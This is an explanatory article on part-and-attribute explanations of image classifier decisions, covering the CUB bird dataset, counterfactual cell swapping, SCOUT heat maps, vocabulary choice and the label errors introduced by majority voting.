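# Explaining an image classifier's decision with named parts and attributes

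## What a part-and-attribute explanation claims

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. Nearly all image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs, so nobody writes down the rules they follow. A part-and-attribute explanation accounts for a single decision in everyday words. It names a part of the object, such as the beak or the belly, and an attribute of that part, which is a property people can see and name, such as being orange, striped or hooked.

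In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) consider a classifier that labels one photograph Sacred Kingfisher and another Stork-billed Kingfisher. They ask how the first photograph would have to differ for the classifier to choose the second label. Their method highlights a region in each photograph, but the region includes both the beak and the forehead. The birds differ in both, so a viewer can't tell from the highlighting alone which difference mattered most. A further step names the colour of the beak as that difference.

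A birdwatcher would find beak colour a reasonable way to tell a Sacred Kingfisher from a Stork-billed Kingfisher. The Australian Bird Study Association's identification sheet, *Sacred Kingfisher* (2015), lists the adult's bill as mostly black, with a pale area under the base of the lower half. The Stork-billed Kingfisher's bill is bright red and much bigger. The bird is also at least 50% longer, and its head is olive-brown rather than blue-green. A classifier could separate the two species by any of these differences, so beak colour might be a real difference between the birds without being the one this network used.

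### From photograph to class score

What the words add depends on how the network computes its answer. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier into two stages. A feature extractor turns the photograph into a coarse grid, and a decision network turns the grid into a score for each class. Vandenhende and colleagues (2022) extend this method, using photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and a 7 by 7 grid of 49 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called its features. In VGG-16, one of the two networks they use, the list has 512 entries. Roughly speaking, each entry measures how strongly some visual pattern appears around that place in the photograph. The network learns these patterns during training, and they have no names.

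For the experiment with words, Vandenhende and colleagues use the other network, ResNet-50, which has about the simplest decision stage there is. It averages each feature over all the cells (global average pooling), multiplies each average by a weight, and adds up the products. Every class has its own set of weights. Write $f_k(i)$ for feature $k$ in cell $i$, $w_k^c$ for the weight of that feature for class $c$, and $N$ for the number of cells. Leaving aside a constant for each class, the class score is

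$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_i f_k(i) \right) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \left( \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i) \right)$$

The second form only changes the order of the adding, but it is useful because the last bracket is a single cell's contribution to the class score, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Overlaying these contributions on the photograph produces a heat map, warm where the cells raised the score. In one of their examples, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

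The formula also shows that a heat map hides which features contributed to a cell's score, because it sums hundreds of them into one number. Suppose a beak cell has two features, redness and length, and both have a weight of 1 for some class. A short red beak with redness 3 and length 0 contributes 3. A long black beak with redness 0 and length 3 also contributes 3, so the map looks the same for both. To recover the difference, someone has to look at how much each feature contributed and then match those unnamed features to words.

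Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the complaint more strongly. She shows two maps of the same photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Maps can differ between classes, as they do for the domed building, but a viewer who sees only the map for the winching class cannot tell whether the others would look different. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested heat maps in an online study. The maps helped participants learn some of the features the system responds to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

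Even the location an explanation gives is approximate. A cell sits over a patch of 32 by 32 pixels but draws on a much wider area, which Vandenhende and colleagues put at 212 pixels across for VGG-16 and 299 for ResNet-50, the latter wider than the photograph. A "beak cell" can therefore carry information from elsewhere on the bird, a problem researchers call leakage.

An ordinary heat map also doesn't show why the classifier chose one class over another. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, a map for a photograph of a Crested Auklet might highlight the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak, but a Red Faced Cormorant shares many of these features. A counterfactual explanation addresses why the classifier chose auklet *rather than* cormorant by describing what would have to differ for it to choose the other class. Goyal and colleagues find this difference by swapping cells between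 the image they want to explain (the query) and an image of the other class (the distractor). For the auklet, their search selects the beak. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) develops this approach further.

### The bird dataset

Most of this work takes its part and attribute names from one collection of photographs, usually known as CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr, about 60 for most species, and described them in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). Five paid online workers per photograph marked the positions of 15 parts, and the dataset records each part as the median of their clicks, a single point with no outline. Workers also answered 28 multiple-choice questions about each bird, including one about belly colour with 15 options. Treating each option as a yes-or-no attribute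 gives 312 attributes, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one part.

A part-attribute is an attribute tied to its part, such as "orange beak". The line between part and attribute is partly a convention. Maji points out in *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques* that one could treat "red beak" and "yellow beak" as two separate parts and do without attributes.

Birds suit the purpose because all species share the same basic parts and differ in small visible ways that field guides already describe. There is also now a decent classifier to explain. The program in the 2011 report identified the right species in 10.3 per cent of photographs when it had to find the parts itself. Vandenhende and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 82.0 per cent in 2022.

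Wah and colleagues warn that part and attribute labels are more open to error and personal judgement than species labels. Vandenhende and colleagues clean them by majority vote (if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having black wings) and work with 77 part-attributes. The cleaned labels describe the species, so they may not match an unusual bird in a particular photograph. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which researchers commonly train a network before specialising it. Vandenhende and colleagues also start from ImageNet training, so their network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

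The two kingfishers are not in CUB, so its labels cannot be used to check the beak-colour answer for this pair. The only kingfishers in the class list in MMFewShot, a software library that includes the dataset, are the Belted, Green, Pied, Ringed and White-breasted. The photographs presumably come from iNaturalist-2021, the other bird collection in the 2022 paper.

### Three claims in one phrase

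The explanation "the colour of the beak" contains at least three claims: that the attribute is present in the image, that it distinguishes the two classes because one has it and the other lacks it, and that the classifier used it. Researchers call an attribute that satisfies the second claim class-discriminative. An explanation is faithful only if the third claim is true.

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) used a Western Grebe to distinguish features that are present in a photograph from features that set a species apart. A caption that mentions the bird's white neck and black back is true of the photograph but would fit a Laysan Albatross just as well. A definition of the species is the same for every grebe, so it doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. They wanted sentences that describe the photograph and also distinguish the species, for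 instance by mentioning the grebe's red eye. They distinguish justification, which tells a user why the visible evidence fits the label, from introspection, which tells how the model reached it. They chose justification over faithfulness to the model because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

An attribute can accurately describe a bird without distinguishing its species or influencing the classifier. The Sacred Kingfisher has buff-white underparts, according to the Australian Museum's *Sacred Kingfisher* page, so "buff belly" is a fair description of a photograph of it. The Stork-billed Kingfisher is also buff below, so the attribute does little to tell the two species apart, and a classifier might give it no weight.

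If a branch hides the bill, "black bill" still distinguishes the species, but the classifier cannot have used it to identify the bird in the photograph. A program that writes explanations may mention it anyway. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes this fault in earlier systems, including the one from 2016. These systems can mention an attribute because it is common in the class, whether or not it is visible in the image. The paper's solution is a second model that scores how well each phrase matches a region of the photograph.

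A classifier can also use an attribute that the bird lacks and that doesn't distinguish its species. Suppose twigs cast shadows across the belly and activate the features that normally respond to stripes, though neither species has a striped belly. If such shadows happened to fall more often on Sacred Kingfishers in the training photographs, the network may have learned a weight for them, so the "striped belly" features now raise that species' score. An explanation that names a striped belly would be false about the bird and useless for telling the species apart, but it would correctly describe the computation, which is what someone looking for faults in the classifier needs to know.

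The more worrying case in practice is probably a plausible phrase that is wrong about the network. For example, the bill may be clearly visible and black, and its colour may separate the two species, while the network uses its size. Since colour and size go together in these birds, a rule about colour would predict the classifier's labels very well. Rudin gives a similar example from criminal justice. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data she has worked with. An "explanation" based on race could therefore reproduce such a model's predictions fairly accurately, although the model never used race.

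Vandenhende and colleagues call their counterfactuals, such as the kingfisher explanation, faithful by design because the search for the region uses the classifier's own output. This is a good argument for trusting the region but a weaker one for trusting the words, since a separate detector names the part and a separately trained attribute model helps produce the attribute scores. Those scores start from the classifier's own class weights, which is some reason to trust them, but the paper also shows a case where a wrong prediction from the attribute model spoils the explanation. The test of the words counts how often the top-ranked attribute belongs to one species and not the other, but an attribute can pass that test without having affected the classifier's score.

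### Explaining a finished classifier or building another

So far, the explanations have been added to an existing classifier. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would rather have people build models that they can read from the start. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the original model, making the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. A concept bottleneck model is one such readable design. It first predicts named attributes, such as "has a black bill", and then computes the class, such as the bird's species, from them. Its explanations may still be unfaithful, even though it computes the class from the named attributes. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) finds that in modern pretrained networks, the features credited to one part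 carry information from the whole object.

A readable replacement also reveals little about why the original classifier made a particular decision, such as confusing two species, because the two classifiers work differently. Rudin's objection still applies to any explanation of the original's decision, which is a reason to test that explanation rigorously.

Explaining a trained classifier's decisions starts with choosing a vocabulary, a fixed list of parts and their attributes, because no later step can name anything outside it. The next steps are to find the region that changes the decision and to name the part in that region. Naming the part narrows the candidates. If it is a beak, for example, only beak attributes remain, and scoring picks one of them. Further tests must check whether the classifier used that attribute and whether the evidence came from the named part. Finding out whether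 the explanation helps anyone takes experiments with users, because even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help them.

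## Choosing the vocabulary

People must recognise what the words in a vocabulary refer to, and a computer must be able to detect the differences between classes that those words mark. Parikh and Grauman (2011) point out in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* that these two demands conflict. Experts can list the properties of every animal in a collection, but the features a program computes from the photographs may not reflect them. A program can also find boundaries in the features that separate the animals, but people may have no word for the difference. One such boundary put elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other, and people who looked at photographs from both sides found no obvious name for the difference.

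Training does not favour differences that have names, so a classifier may well rely on unnamed ones. In that case, no list of words can describe its decision completely.

### A loop between program and person

Parikh and Grauman let a program propose attributes and a person name them. Each attribute is a yes-or-no function of a photograph's features. A second classifier, $h$, sees only the yes-or-no answers and has to work out the class from them, so its mistakes reveal what the vocabulary is missing. If the only attribute so far is "white", for example, $h$ gets the same answer for polar bears and sheep and can't tell them apart. One round of the loop goes like this:

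1. The program runs $h$ on the training photographs and counts how often it mistakes each class for each other class. The table of counts is called a confusion matrix.
2. It treats the table as a graph in which a strong link joins two classes that $h$ often confuses, and cuts the graph where the links are weak. Each piece is a group of classes that the current vocabulary fails to separate.
3. Within one group, it looks for a hyperplane, which is a flat boundary in feature space, that splits the photographs with as wide a gap as possible. It then moves each photograph to the side where most of its class already is and fits the boundary again. The new boundary is the candidate attribute.
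4. It estimates the probability that people could name the candidate, and drops the candidate if the probability is too low.
5. It shows a person a collage of 45 photographs, in 15 columns of three, running from one side of the boundary to the other.
6. The person names the property that changes across the collage or rejects the candidate. A named attribute joins the vocabulary, and the program retrains $h$. After a rejection it moves on to another group of confused classes.

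A hyperplane can be written as a list of numbers (a direction and an offset), and Parikh and Grauman suspected that the hyperplanes with names occupy only some regions of the space of all hyperplanes. In step 4, they therefore fit a statistical model to the hyperplanes that people have already accepted and use it to judge new ones. The program skips this step until it has at least three accepted examples. For the collage, it picks photographs close to the median in every direction except the one across the boundary, so that little else changes from left to right.

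Parikh and Grauman tested the loop on eight kinds of outdoor scene and eight animals, with 200 training photographs per class. They used two sets of features, one for colour and one, called Gist, for overall layout. Eight classes allow 247 different groups of two or more, so each collection and feature set had 247 candidates. Twenty online workers looked at each collage, named the property and rated how obvious it was from 1 to 4. A property counted as nameable if its average rating was above 3. With these answers, they could simulate the loop as often as they liked.

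The guess about geometry held up, as the model predicted nameability significantly better than chance for both collections and both feature sets. Filtering the candidates this way also produced more named attributes for the same human effort. On the animals, the loop's attributes led to more accurate classification than 54 attributes compiled by cognitive scientists. On the scenes, they led to more accurate classification than an expert list of six properties, such as openness and depth, with colour features, but less accurate classification with Gist, which was designed to capture exactly those properties. An expert list can therefore work very well when somebody has matched the features to the words, but nobody does this for the features that a neural network learns.

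The loop accepts any features, so in principle it could run on those of the network to be explained, but the choice of words would remain a difficulty. For the 50 most obvious candidates, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word, and for the 50 subtlest only about six did. Parikh and Grauman accept this because they want to predict whether a name exists and leave the choice of name to the user. That is reasonable for a classifier, but someone reading an explanation has only the word to rely on. Some of the names for animal attributes were "lonely", "unfriendly" and "endangered", which would be odd descriptions of a photograph. In a supplement with the raw answers, Parikh and Grauman acknowledge some errors but find the answers strongly consistent, especially for the nameable candidates.

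### Other sources of words

Expert lists remain the usual choice for birds. Their words come from field guides, so birdwatchers already know them, and CUB supplies labels for them. But the experts who wrote the lists weren't thinking about what a program can detect.

In *Discovering Localized Attributes for Fine-grained Recognition*, Duan, Parikh and colleagues (2012) adapted the loop to find attributes of particular places on an animal. Their program takes the two species it confuses most and divides each photograph into 100 to 150 overlapping regions. It then selects one region from each photograph of the first species, choosing regions that resemble one another and differ from those in photographs of the second. In one run, the selection converged on the birds' red heads after three iterations. The program searches for five candidates at once and penalizes overlap so that they don't all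 cover the same spot. A recommender then proposes the candidates that appear at a consistent place on the animal, since people are more likely to find these meaningful.

Ten workers named the highlighted region of each candidate and described it. On three small sets of CUB species, including one of five warblers, the resulting attributes classified the birds better than CUB's own list did. Workers also came up with "sharp bill", which is missing from that list. Duan and colleagues kept to small sets because their experiments collected answers for every pair of species in advance, which would have taken about a million responses for all 200. Ordinary use requires far fewer responses because workers answer only for the pairs the program confuses most. The detectors were far from reliable. On tests where guessing would score 50 per cent, they scored 83.3 per cent for red eyes, 71.2 for blue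 wings and 60.3 for orange legs.

People can also compare two images directly. Su, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games*, showed workers 9,400 pairs of aeroplane photographs and asked for five differences per pair, in the form "round nose vs. pointy nose". They discarded about 15 per cent of the answers after a consistency check. The answers included properties missing from the expert list for these aeroplanes, such as whether the door is above the wing. The format also suits counterfactual explanations, which compare two images.

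The order of the answers also seems informative. Su and colleagues trained a program to guess which photograph of a pair a phrase describes. It was right for 92.3 per cent of the phrases that people had written first and 81.6 per cent of those they had written fifth. The researchers aren't sure whether the first phrases are more discriminative or just more common in the training data. Workers saw random pairs of photographs, so they also wrote "facing right" and "in the air", which describe the photograph and not the type of aeroplane. Showing several photographs of each class would probably make such phrases less common.

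Getting the vocabulary from a language model takes the least effort. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask GPT-3 which visual features help to distinguish each class in a photograph. They score the answers with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. An earlier method used 50 phrases per class, or 10,000 for CUB, which is too many to read through. Yan and colleagues reduce the pool to a chosen number of phrases, $K$. They first train $K$ vectors to separate the classes, with a penalty that keeps them close to CLIP's vectors for the phrases. They then replace each trained vector with the nearest phrase they haven't already chosen. A linear classifier predicts the class from the CLIP scores for the $K$ phrases.

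| Dataset | Classes | Short list | Accuracy | Longer list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 200 | 32 phrases | 60.3% | 400 phrases | 64.1% |
| Flowers | 102 | 32 phrases | 80.9% | 204 phrases | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals) | 100 | 64 phrases | 73.3% | 200 phrases | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | 10 | 8 phrases | 77.5% | 20 phrases | 88.0% |

For the birds, 32 well-chosen phrases do nearly as well as 400, while 32 picked evenly from the pool reach only 40.6 per cent. Sixteen pruned phrases match all 312 of CUB's human-labelled attributes (48.6 against 47.4 per cent). Part of this advantage comes from the scoring rather than the wording, because a graded CLIP score carries more information than a yes or no. Human-written attributes reach 52.6 per cent when CLIP scores them.

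These accuracies are weaker evidence about the words than they seem. Yan and colleagues made up phrases from one to five random English words, and 512 of these classified the birds as well as 512 phrases from GPT-3. They attribute this to CLIP placing random phrases in nearly perpendicular directions. When there are as many such directions as image features, they preserve all the information in the image, whatever the phrases mean. With 64 phrases, the random ones did far worse, so accuracy with a short list is better evidence that the words matter. Even then, 32 phrases chosen from a pool written for the ImageNet classes scored 60.4 per cent on CUB, slightly more than those written for CUB's own species, perhaps partly because ImageNet includes birds. The accuracies also come from new classifiers that run on the phrases, so a phrase that works well there may play no part in the network that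 someone wants to explain.

### Majority voting and its errors

Once the attributes are chosen, someone has to label which photographs show them. In CUB, a single online worker labelled each photograph and rated how certain each answer was. Most researchers use a majority vote of these answers, which gives every photograph of a species the same labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step that cuts the 312 attributes to 112 by dropping those that too few species have after the vote. An explanation has to tie each attribute to a part, so Vandenhende and colleagues kept only attributes whose parts have a marked keypoint in CUB, which left 77.

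The vote removes many mistakes but introduces others. If most Savannah Sparrows in the data have a striped breast, one photographed from behind still gets that label. Saralajew and colleagues compared the cleaned labels with the workers' original answers and found that they agree for only about 82 per cent of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers were most certain about raises this to just 84 per cent and throws away almost half the data, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement. They identify three causes: the attribute is hidden in the photograph, the bird differs from most of its species, or the worker made a mistake. One worker labelled the body and tail in a photograph that shows only the bird's head.

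Disagreements like the one over the sparrow seen from behind are the less common kind. In 64 to 65 per cent of disagreements, the worker saw the attribute but the cleaned label marks it as absent from the species. This can happen when the sexes look different. Female Indigo Buntings are mostly brown, but if most of the photographs show blue males, the vote labels the females blue too. An explanation based on these labels might then describe a brown bird as blue.

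The cleaned labels also affect what an attribute detector learns. All photographs of a species have the same labels, so a detector can get every label right by recognising the species, without using the attribute itself. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a detector which reported only what each photograph shows would match the cleaned labels about 82 per cent of the time. Much higher accuracy suggests that the detector is using other clues to the species. Vandenhende and colleagues trained their attribute detectors on features averaged over the whole photograph, so nothing forced the "striped breast" detector to use the breast. They also tested their explanations against the cleaned labels, so the test can't reveal errors that the labels and detectors share.

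Going back to the original answers only partly solves the problem. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers to identify the species from the workers' answers alone, and the best was right for 37.5 per cent of photographs. The answers are noisy and leave out much of what distinguishes one species from another. A sensible compromise for explanations is to use the cleaned labels to learn what is typical of a species and the original ones to check what a particular photograph shows.

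Recent research has put more effort into coping with bad labels than into replacing them. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds errors to the labels to measure the damage. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) changes how the model learns so that wrong labels do less harm. Both start from the 112 cleaned attributes, as does *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), in which all photographs of a species still share the same labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) considers large pretrained models as a source of labels, but uses a fixed list of attributes that people have already labelled. Using these models may therefore save labelling work without filling the gaps in the list.

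### A pair of species that the list can't separate

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, searched CUB's attribute data for the two most similar species and found the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, whose most likely attributes are identical. But they learned from a birdwatching website that the grosbeak has a bigger, heavier beak. They call the species otherwise visually identical, a slight exaggeration because male grosbeaks also have chestnut wing bars.

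Suppose a network identifies a photograph as an Indigo Bunting, and replacing one beak cell with one from a grosbeak changes the prediction. The part detector correctly identifies the beak, and the explanation must then use one of the nine beak attributes in the cleaned CUB list: the colours grey, black and buff; two lengths relative to the head; and four shapes (dagger, cone, all-purpose and hooked like a seabird's). None describes how thick or heavy a beak is.

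The scoring step will still produce an answer, because it ranks whatever attributes it has and returns the top one. If that is "grey beak", the user is told that the beak's colour mattered, when the network may have used the beak's size. The explanation would then be wrong even though every step worked as designed. Testing it against the labels wouldn't help much either, because if the cleaned labels of the two species are also identical, no attribute on the list can count as a correct answer.

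Labelling the existing attributes more carefully can't fix this, because the vocabulary lacks the necessary word. Comparing photographs of the two species side by side, as Su and colleagues did with aeroplanes, would probably produce "thicker beak" quite quickly. Parikh and Grauman's loop might also find it, since it looks for new attributes among classes that the existing attributes fail to separate.

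Tao and Shokri mark the beak with a small square instead of naming it, and train the network to rely on that region. They also trained ten networks on the same 60 photographs of the two species without the squares. On average, two of these networks gave the same answer for only 58 per cent of the test photographs. With the squares, agreement rose to 87 per cent. Some of the disagreement is probably error, but it may also mean that networks with the same training photographs learn different cues. A vocabulary that suits one network might then miss cues that another uses.

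### Checking a list before using it

A check for coverage starts with the pairs of classes that the classifier confuses most. The check for each pair is a count of the attributes that one class has and the other lacks. If the count is zero, as it may be for the bunting and the grosbeak, the list needs a word that distinguishes the two classes before anyone relies on an explanation for that pair.

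Reading the list part by part also helps. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) groups the cleaned CUB attributes by part, with nine for the breast but only one, "black", for the eye. An explanation using this list couldn't mention the Western Grebe's red eye. It also couldn't say that the Stork-billed Kingfisher's bill is red, only that it isn't black. (Vandenhende and colleagues give "orange" as an example of a beak attribute, so their 77 may include some colours that this list lacks.) The cleaning caused these gaps by dropping attributes that few species have, even though a rare attribute is often the best way to recognise a species.

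Researchers can also leave gaps in the vocabulary on purpose. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* includes tests on a version of CUB with only 22 attributes, which cover features such as bill shape and breast colour but not the belly. Running an explanation method on a reduced list would show whether the method still gives confident answers when the correct attribute is missing.

Each photograph needs to be checked for which parts are visible. CUB records this, along with how certain the worker was about each attribute. In one of their tests, Saralajew and colleagues used an attribute only if the keypoint of its part was visible and the worker had marked the attribute as present with a certainty of at least 3 out of 4. The same rule would stop an explanation from naming the breast of a bird seen from behind. The rule matters most for details of the wing and tail, which are often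 hidden. New photographs have no such records, so a part detector has to determine which parts are visible.

Checking agreement requires several people to label the same photographs, but in CUB only one worker labelled each. Even careful workers may disagree because they understand a word differently. Kovashka and Grauman (2015), in *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, gave workers dictionary definitions of 12 attributes, such as "open" for shoes, and asked which photographs fitted. Some people may call a shoe open because it shows the toes, others because it has no back. A majority vote treats the smaller group as mistaken, so Kovashka and Grauman look for groups of workers who use a word in the same way and train a separate detector for each group. They expect fewer such problems with the concrete parts in field guides, but even colours can be ambiguous, since "brown"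 may mean chocolate to one person and a more golden colour to another.

If people do split into groups, the list needs a more precise word. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, renamed some attributes to make them less ambiguous before showing them to participants. To keep the task manageable, they used only six attributes for telling two sparrow species apart, including "striped chest" and "warm-colored eyebrow".

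Redundancy is easy to measure on cleaned labels because, after the vote, each attribute is a list of 200 yes-or-no answers, one per species. If two attributes have the same answers, no detector trained on them can learn the difference, and an explanation could name either one. The cleaned CUB list includes "brown back", "brown upperparts" and "brown" as the bird's main colour, which probably overlap a lot. An explanation could merge such attributes or keep only the one that names a definite part, here the back.

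Phrases from a language model rarely come with labels for each species, but one can compare their CLIP scores across many photographs in the same way. Repeating Yan and colleagues' experiment with an equal number of random phrases is also worthwhile for these lists. If the classifier is just as accurate with the random phrases, its accuracy is no evidence that the model relies on the meaning of the words on the list.

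## Finding the region that changes the decision

An explanation in words needs a region to describe. A heat map for one class is a weak way to find that region because it also highlights features that the other class shares. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, add that heat maps work well for an object in front of a large background. A close-up of a bird has little background, so the map often covers the whole bird. They compare a Cardinal with a Summer Tanager. Males of both species are mostly red, so someone describing the most strongly highlighted part of the map might well choose "red", which doesn't distinguish the two birds.

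Heat maps are no better at explaining a classifier's mistakes than its correct answers. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, find that the maps often look much the same in both cases. For example, the highlighted pixels cover the bird both when the classifier correctly answers "Laysan albatross" and when it wrongly answers "Frigatebird".

Contrastive methods look for evidence that separates two given classes. SCOUT does this by combining heat maps, while Goyal and colleagues exchange cells between two photographs. Vandenhende and colleagues also exchange cells, but favour exchanges between matching parts.

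### Combining three heat maps

SCOUT gives each cell $i$ of a photograph a score for the predicted class $A$ against another class $B$:

$$d_i = a_i^A \cdot \left( \max_j a_j^B - a_i^B \right) \cdot a_i^s$$

Here $a_i^A$ is the cell's value in the heat map for class $A$. Wang and Vasconcelos compute it by multiplying each feature in the cell by the rate at which the probability of $A$ rises with that feature, then adding up the products. The second factor inverts the heat map for $B$, so it is large when the cell contributes little to $B$. The third, $a_i^s$, comes from a heat map for the classifier's confidence, which can be as simple as the highest probability it gives to any class. This map is usually sharper than the other two, which helps when the classes differ only in a small detail.

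Suppose a cell on the red breast scores 0.9 for Cardinal and 0.9 for Summer Tanager, and no other cell scores higher for the tanager. The second factor is then 0, and so is the product. A cell on the Cardinal's black face might score 0.8 for Cardinal, 0.2 for the tanager and 0.9 for confidence, which makes the product 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5. The face now scores higher than the breast, although the breast scored higher on the original map.

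Applying a cut-off to the scores gives a region. Repeating the calculation on a photograph of class $B$, with the classes reversed, gives a second region to show beside the first. For a Laysan and a Sooty Albatross, the regions include the throat and bill. The Laysan has a white throat and a yellow bill, while both are black in the Sooty.

To test the method on CUB, Wang and Vasconcelos counted a part as correct if its labelled attributes differed enough between the two species. The combined map found these parts better than a heat map for one class did. The gain was larger when the second class was a smaller network's guess, which tends to be a similar species. The standard was lenient, because four in five combinations of a part and a species pair counted as correct. The correct answers came from the birds' attributes, so a region could score well without having influenced the classifier.

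With VGG-16, SCOUT processed 26.5 images a second, compared with 0.02 for the cell swapping of Goyal and colleagues, and it was usually at least as accurate. But it computes each region from its own photograph, so nothing ensures that the two regions show the same part. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the parts in the two regions was only about 0.15 when each region was the size of one cell. It rose to 0.5 when the regions covered 10 per cent of the image with VGG-16 or 20 per cent with ResNet-50, but regions that large may contain several parts, which makes it harder to choose a word. SCOUT also doesn't check whether exchanging the regions would change the classifier's answer.

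### Swapping cells between two photographs

Goyal and colleagues make that exchange and observe what the classifier does. Write $I$ for the query and $c$ for its predicted class, and $I'$ and $c'$ for the distractor and its class. The feature extractor is $f$, and its output is a table with one row per cell and one column per feature. The decision network, $g$, turns the table into a probability for each class. A swap edits the query's table:

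$$f(I^*) = (\mathbb{1} - \mathbf{a}) \circ f(I) + \mathbf{a} \circ P f(I')$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ has one entry for each of the 49 query cells, 1 if the cell is to be replaced and 0 if it stays. $\mathbb{1}$ is a vector of 49 ones, and $\circ$ multiplies each row of a table by the matching entry of the vector. The permutation matrix $P$ reorders the rows of the distractor's table so that each replacement lines up with the cell it replaces. To put distractor cell 30 in the place of query cell 12, for example, $P$ moves row 30 to position 12, and $\mathbf{a}$ is 1 at position 12 and 0 elsewhere. The left-hand side refers to an edited photograph $I^*$, but only the edited table exists.

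The aim is to change the prediction to $c'$ with as few replacements as possible. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since there are about 2.8 million ways to make even two swaps. Goyal and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which picks the best single swap each time:

1. Replace one of the 49 query cells with one of the 49 distractor cells, and do this for every pairing. That gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 edited tables.
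2. Run $g$ on each table and keep the swap that gives $c'$ the highest probability.
3. If the classifier still prefers $c$, search again from the edited table, leaving out swaps already made.
4. Stop when $c'$ overtakes $c$.

The search can miss two swaps that work well together but poorly alone, so the result may not be the smallest possible change. For larger grids, Goyal and colleagues offer a faster version that uses gradual optimisation instead of trying every pairing. It found the same solution as the full search in about 80 per cent of cases.

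On CUB, changing the prediction took an average of 5.3 swaps when the second class was the species with the most similar attributes, and 7.4 when it was a random species. The choice of distractor photograph mattered less than the choice of class. The search picked the same query cell 78 per cent of the time across different photographs of the same species, but 42 per cent of the time across different species, as expected if the explanation depends on the comparison.

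The swaps can also help explain mistakes. In one example, the network took a Red-winged Blackbird for a Bronzed Cowbird, probably because the red patch on its wing was hard to see. When the search compared this photograph with another of a Red-winged Blackbird, it copied the red patch from the second photograph into the first.

Other swaps make little sense to a person. In one, the legs of the distractor bird replace the query bird's head. Vandenhende and colleagues show another in which a head replaces a wing. The formula for the class score suggests why this happens. Take a network that averages its cells and then applies weights, and let $D(i)$ be the contribution of query cell $i$ to class $c'$ minus its contribution to class $c$. Let $D'(j)$ be the same difference for distractor cell $j$. Swapping the two cells changes the gap between the class scores by

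$$\Delta (S_{c'} - S_c) = \frac{1}{N} \left( D'(j) - D(i) \right)$$

The two terms don't depend on each other, so the largest change comes from removing the query cell that most favours $c$ and inserting the distractor cell that most favours $c'$, whatever those cells show. If the first is on a wing and the second on a head, the edit replaces a wing with a head. VGG-16's decision stage is more complicated, and a cell's position matters, but the search still doesn't reward matching parts.

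A mismatched swap is especially bad for an explanation in words, because a sentence like "The wing should look like this head" doesn't name a property that one bird has and the other lacks.

### Favouring swaps between matching parts

Vandenhende and colleagues add a term that rewards swaps between similar-looking parts. The term uses features that a second network, $u$, computes for the same 49 cells. This network was trained with DeepCluster on unlabeled ImageNet photographs, so no one has to mark the parts. The bird classifier's own features are less suitable because they are trained to distinguish one kind of beak from another, while the term requires similar features for all beaks.

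For query cell $i$ and distractor cell $j$, the matching term is

$$\mathcal{L}_s(i, j) = \frac{\exp\left( u(I)_i \cdot u(I')_j / \tau \right)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\left( u(I)_i \cdot u(I')_{j'} / \tau \right)}$$

where $u(I)_i$ is the list of features for cell $i$ and the dot product measures how similar two lists are. The sum runs over all distractor cells $j'$, so for each query cell the values add up to 1. They can be read as estimated probabilities that each distractor cell shows the same part. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the term favours the best match. If the dot product is 0.9 for one distractor cell and 0.6 for another, the first gets about 20 times the probability of the second.

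The search then picks the swap that maximises

$$\log g_{c'}\left( f(I^*) \right) + \lambda \log \mathcal{L}_s(i, j)$$

The first term is the old objective, the logarithm of the probability of class $c'$ after the swap. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much matching counts, and Vandenhende and colleagues use 0.4. Suppose a beak-to-beak swap has a matching probability of 0.5 and a wing-to-head swap has one of 0.01. The method then picks the wing-to-head swap only if it makes class $c'$ nearly five times as probable as the beak-to-beak swap does.

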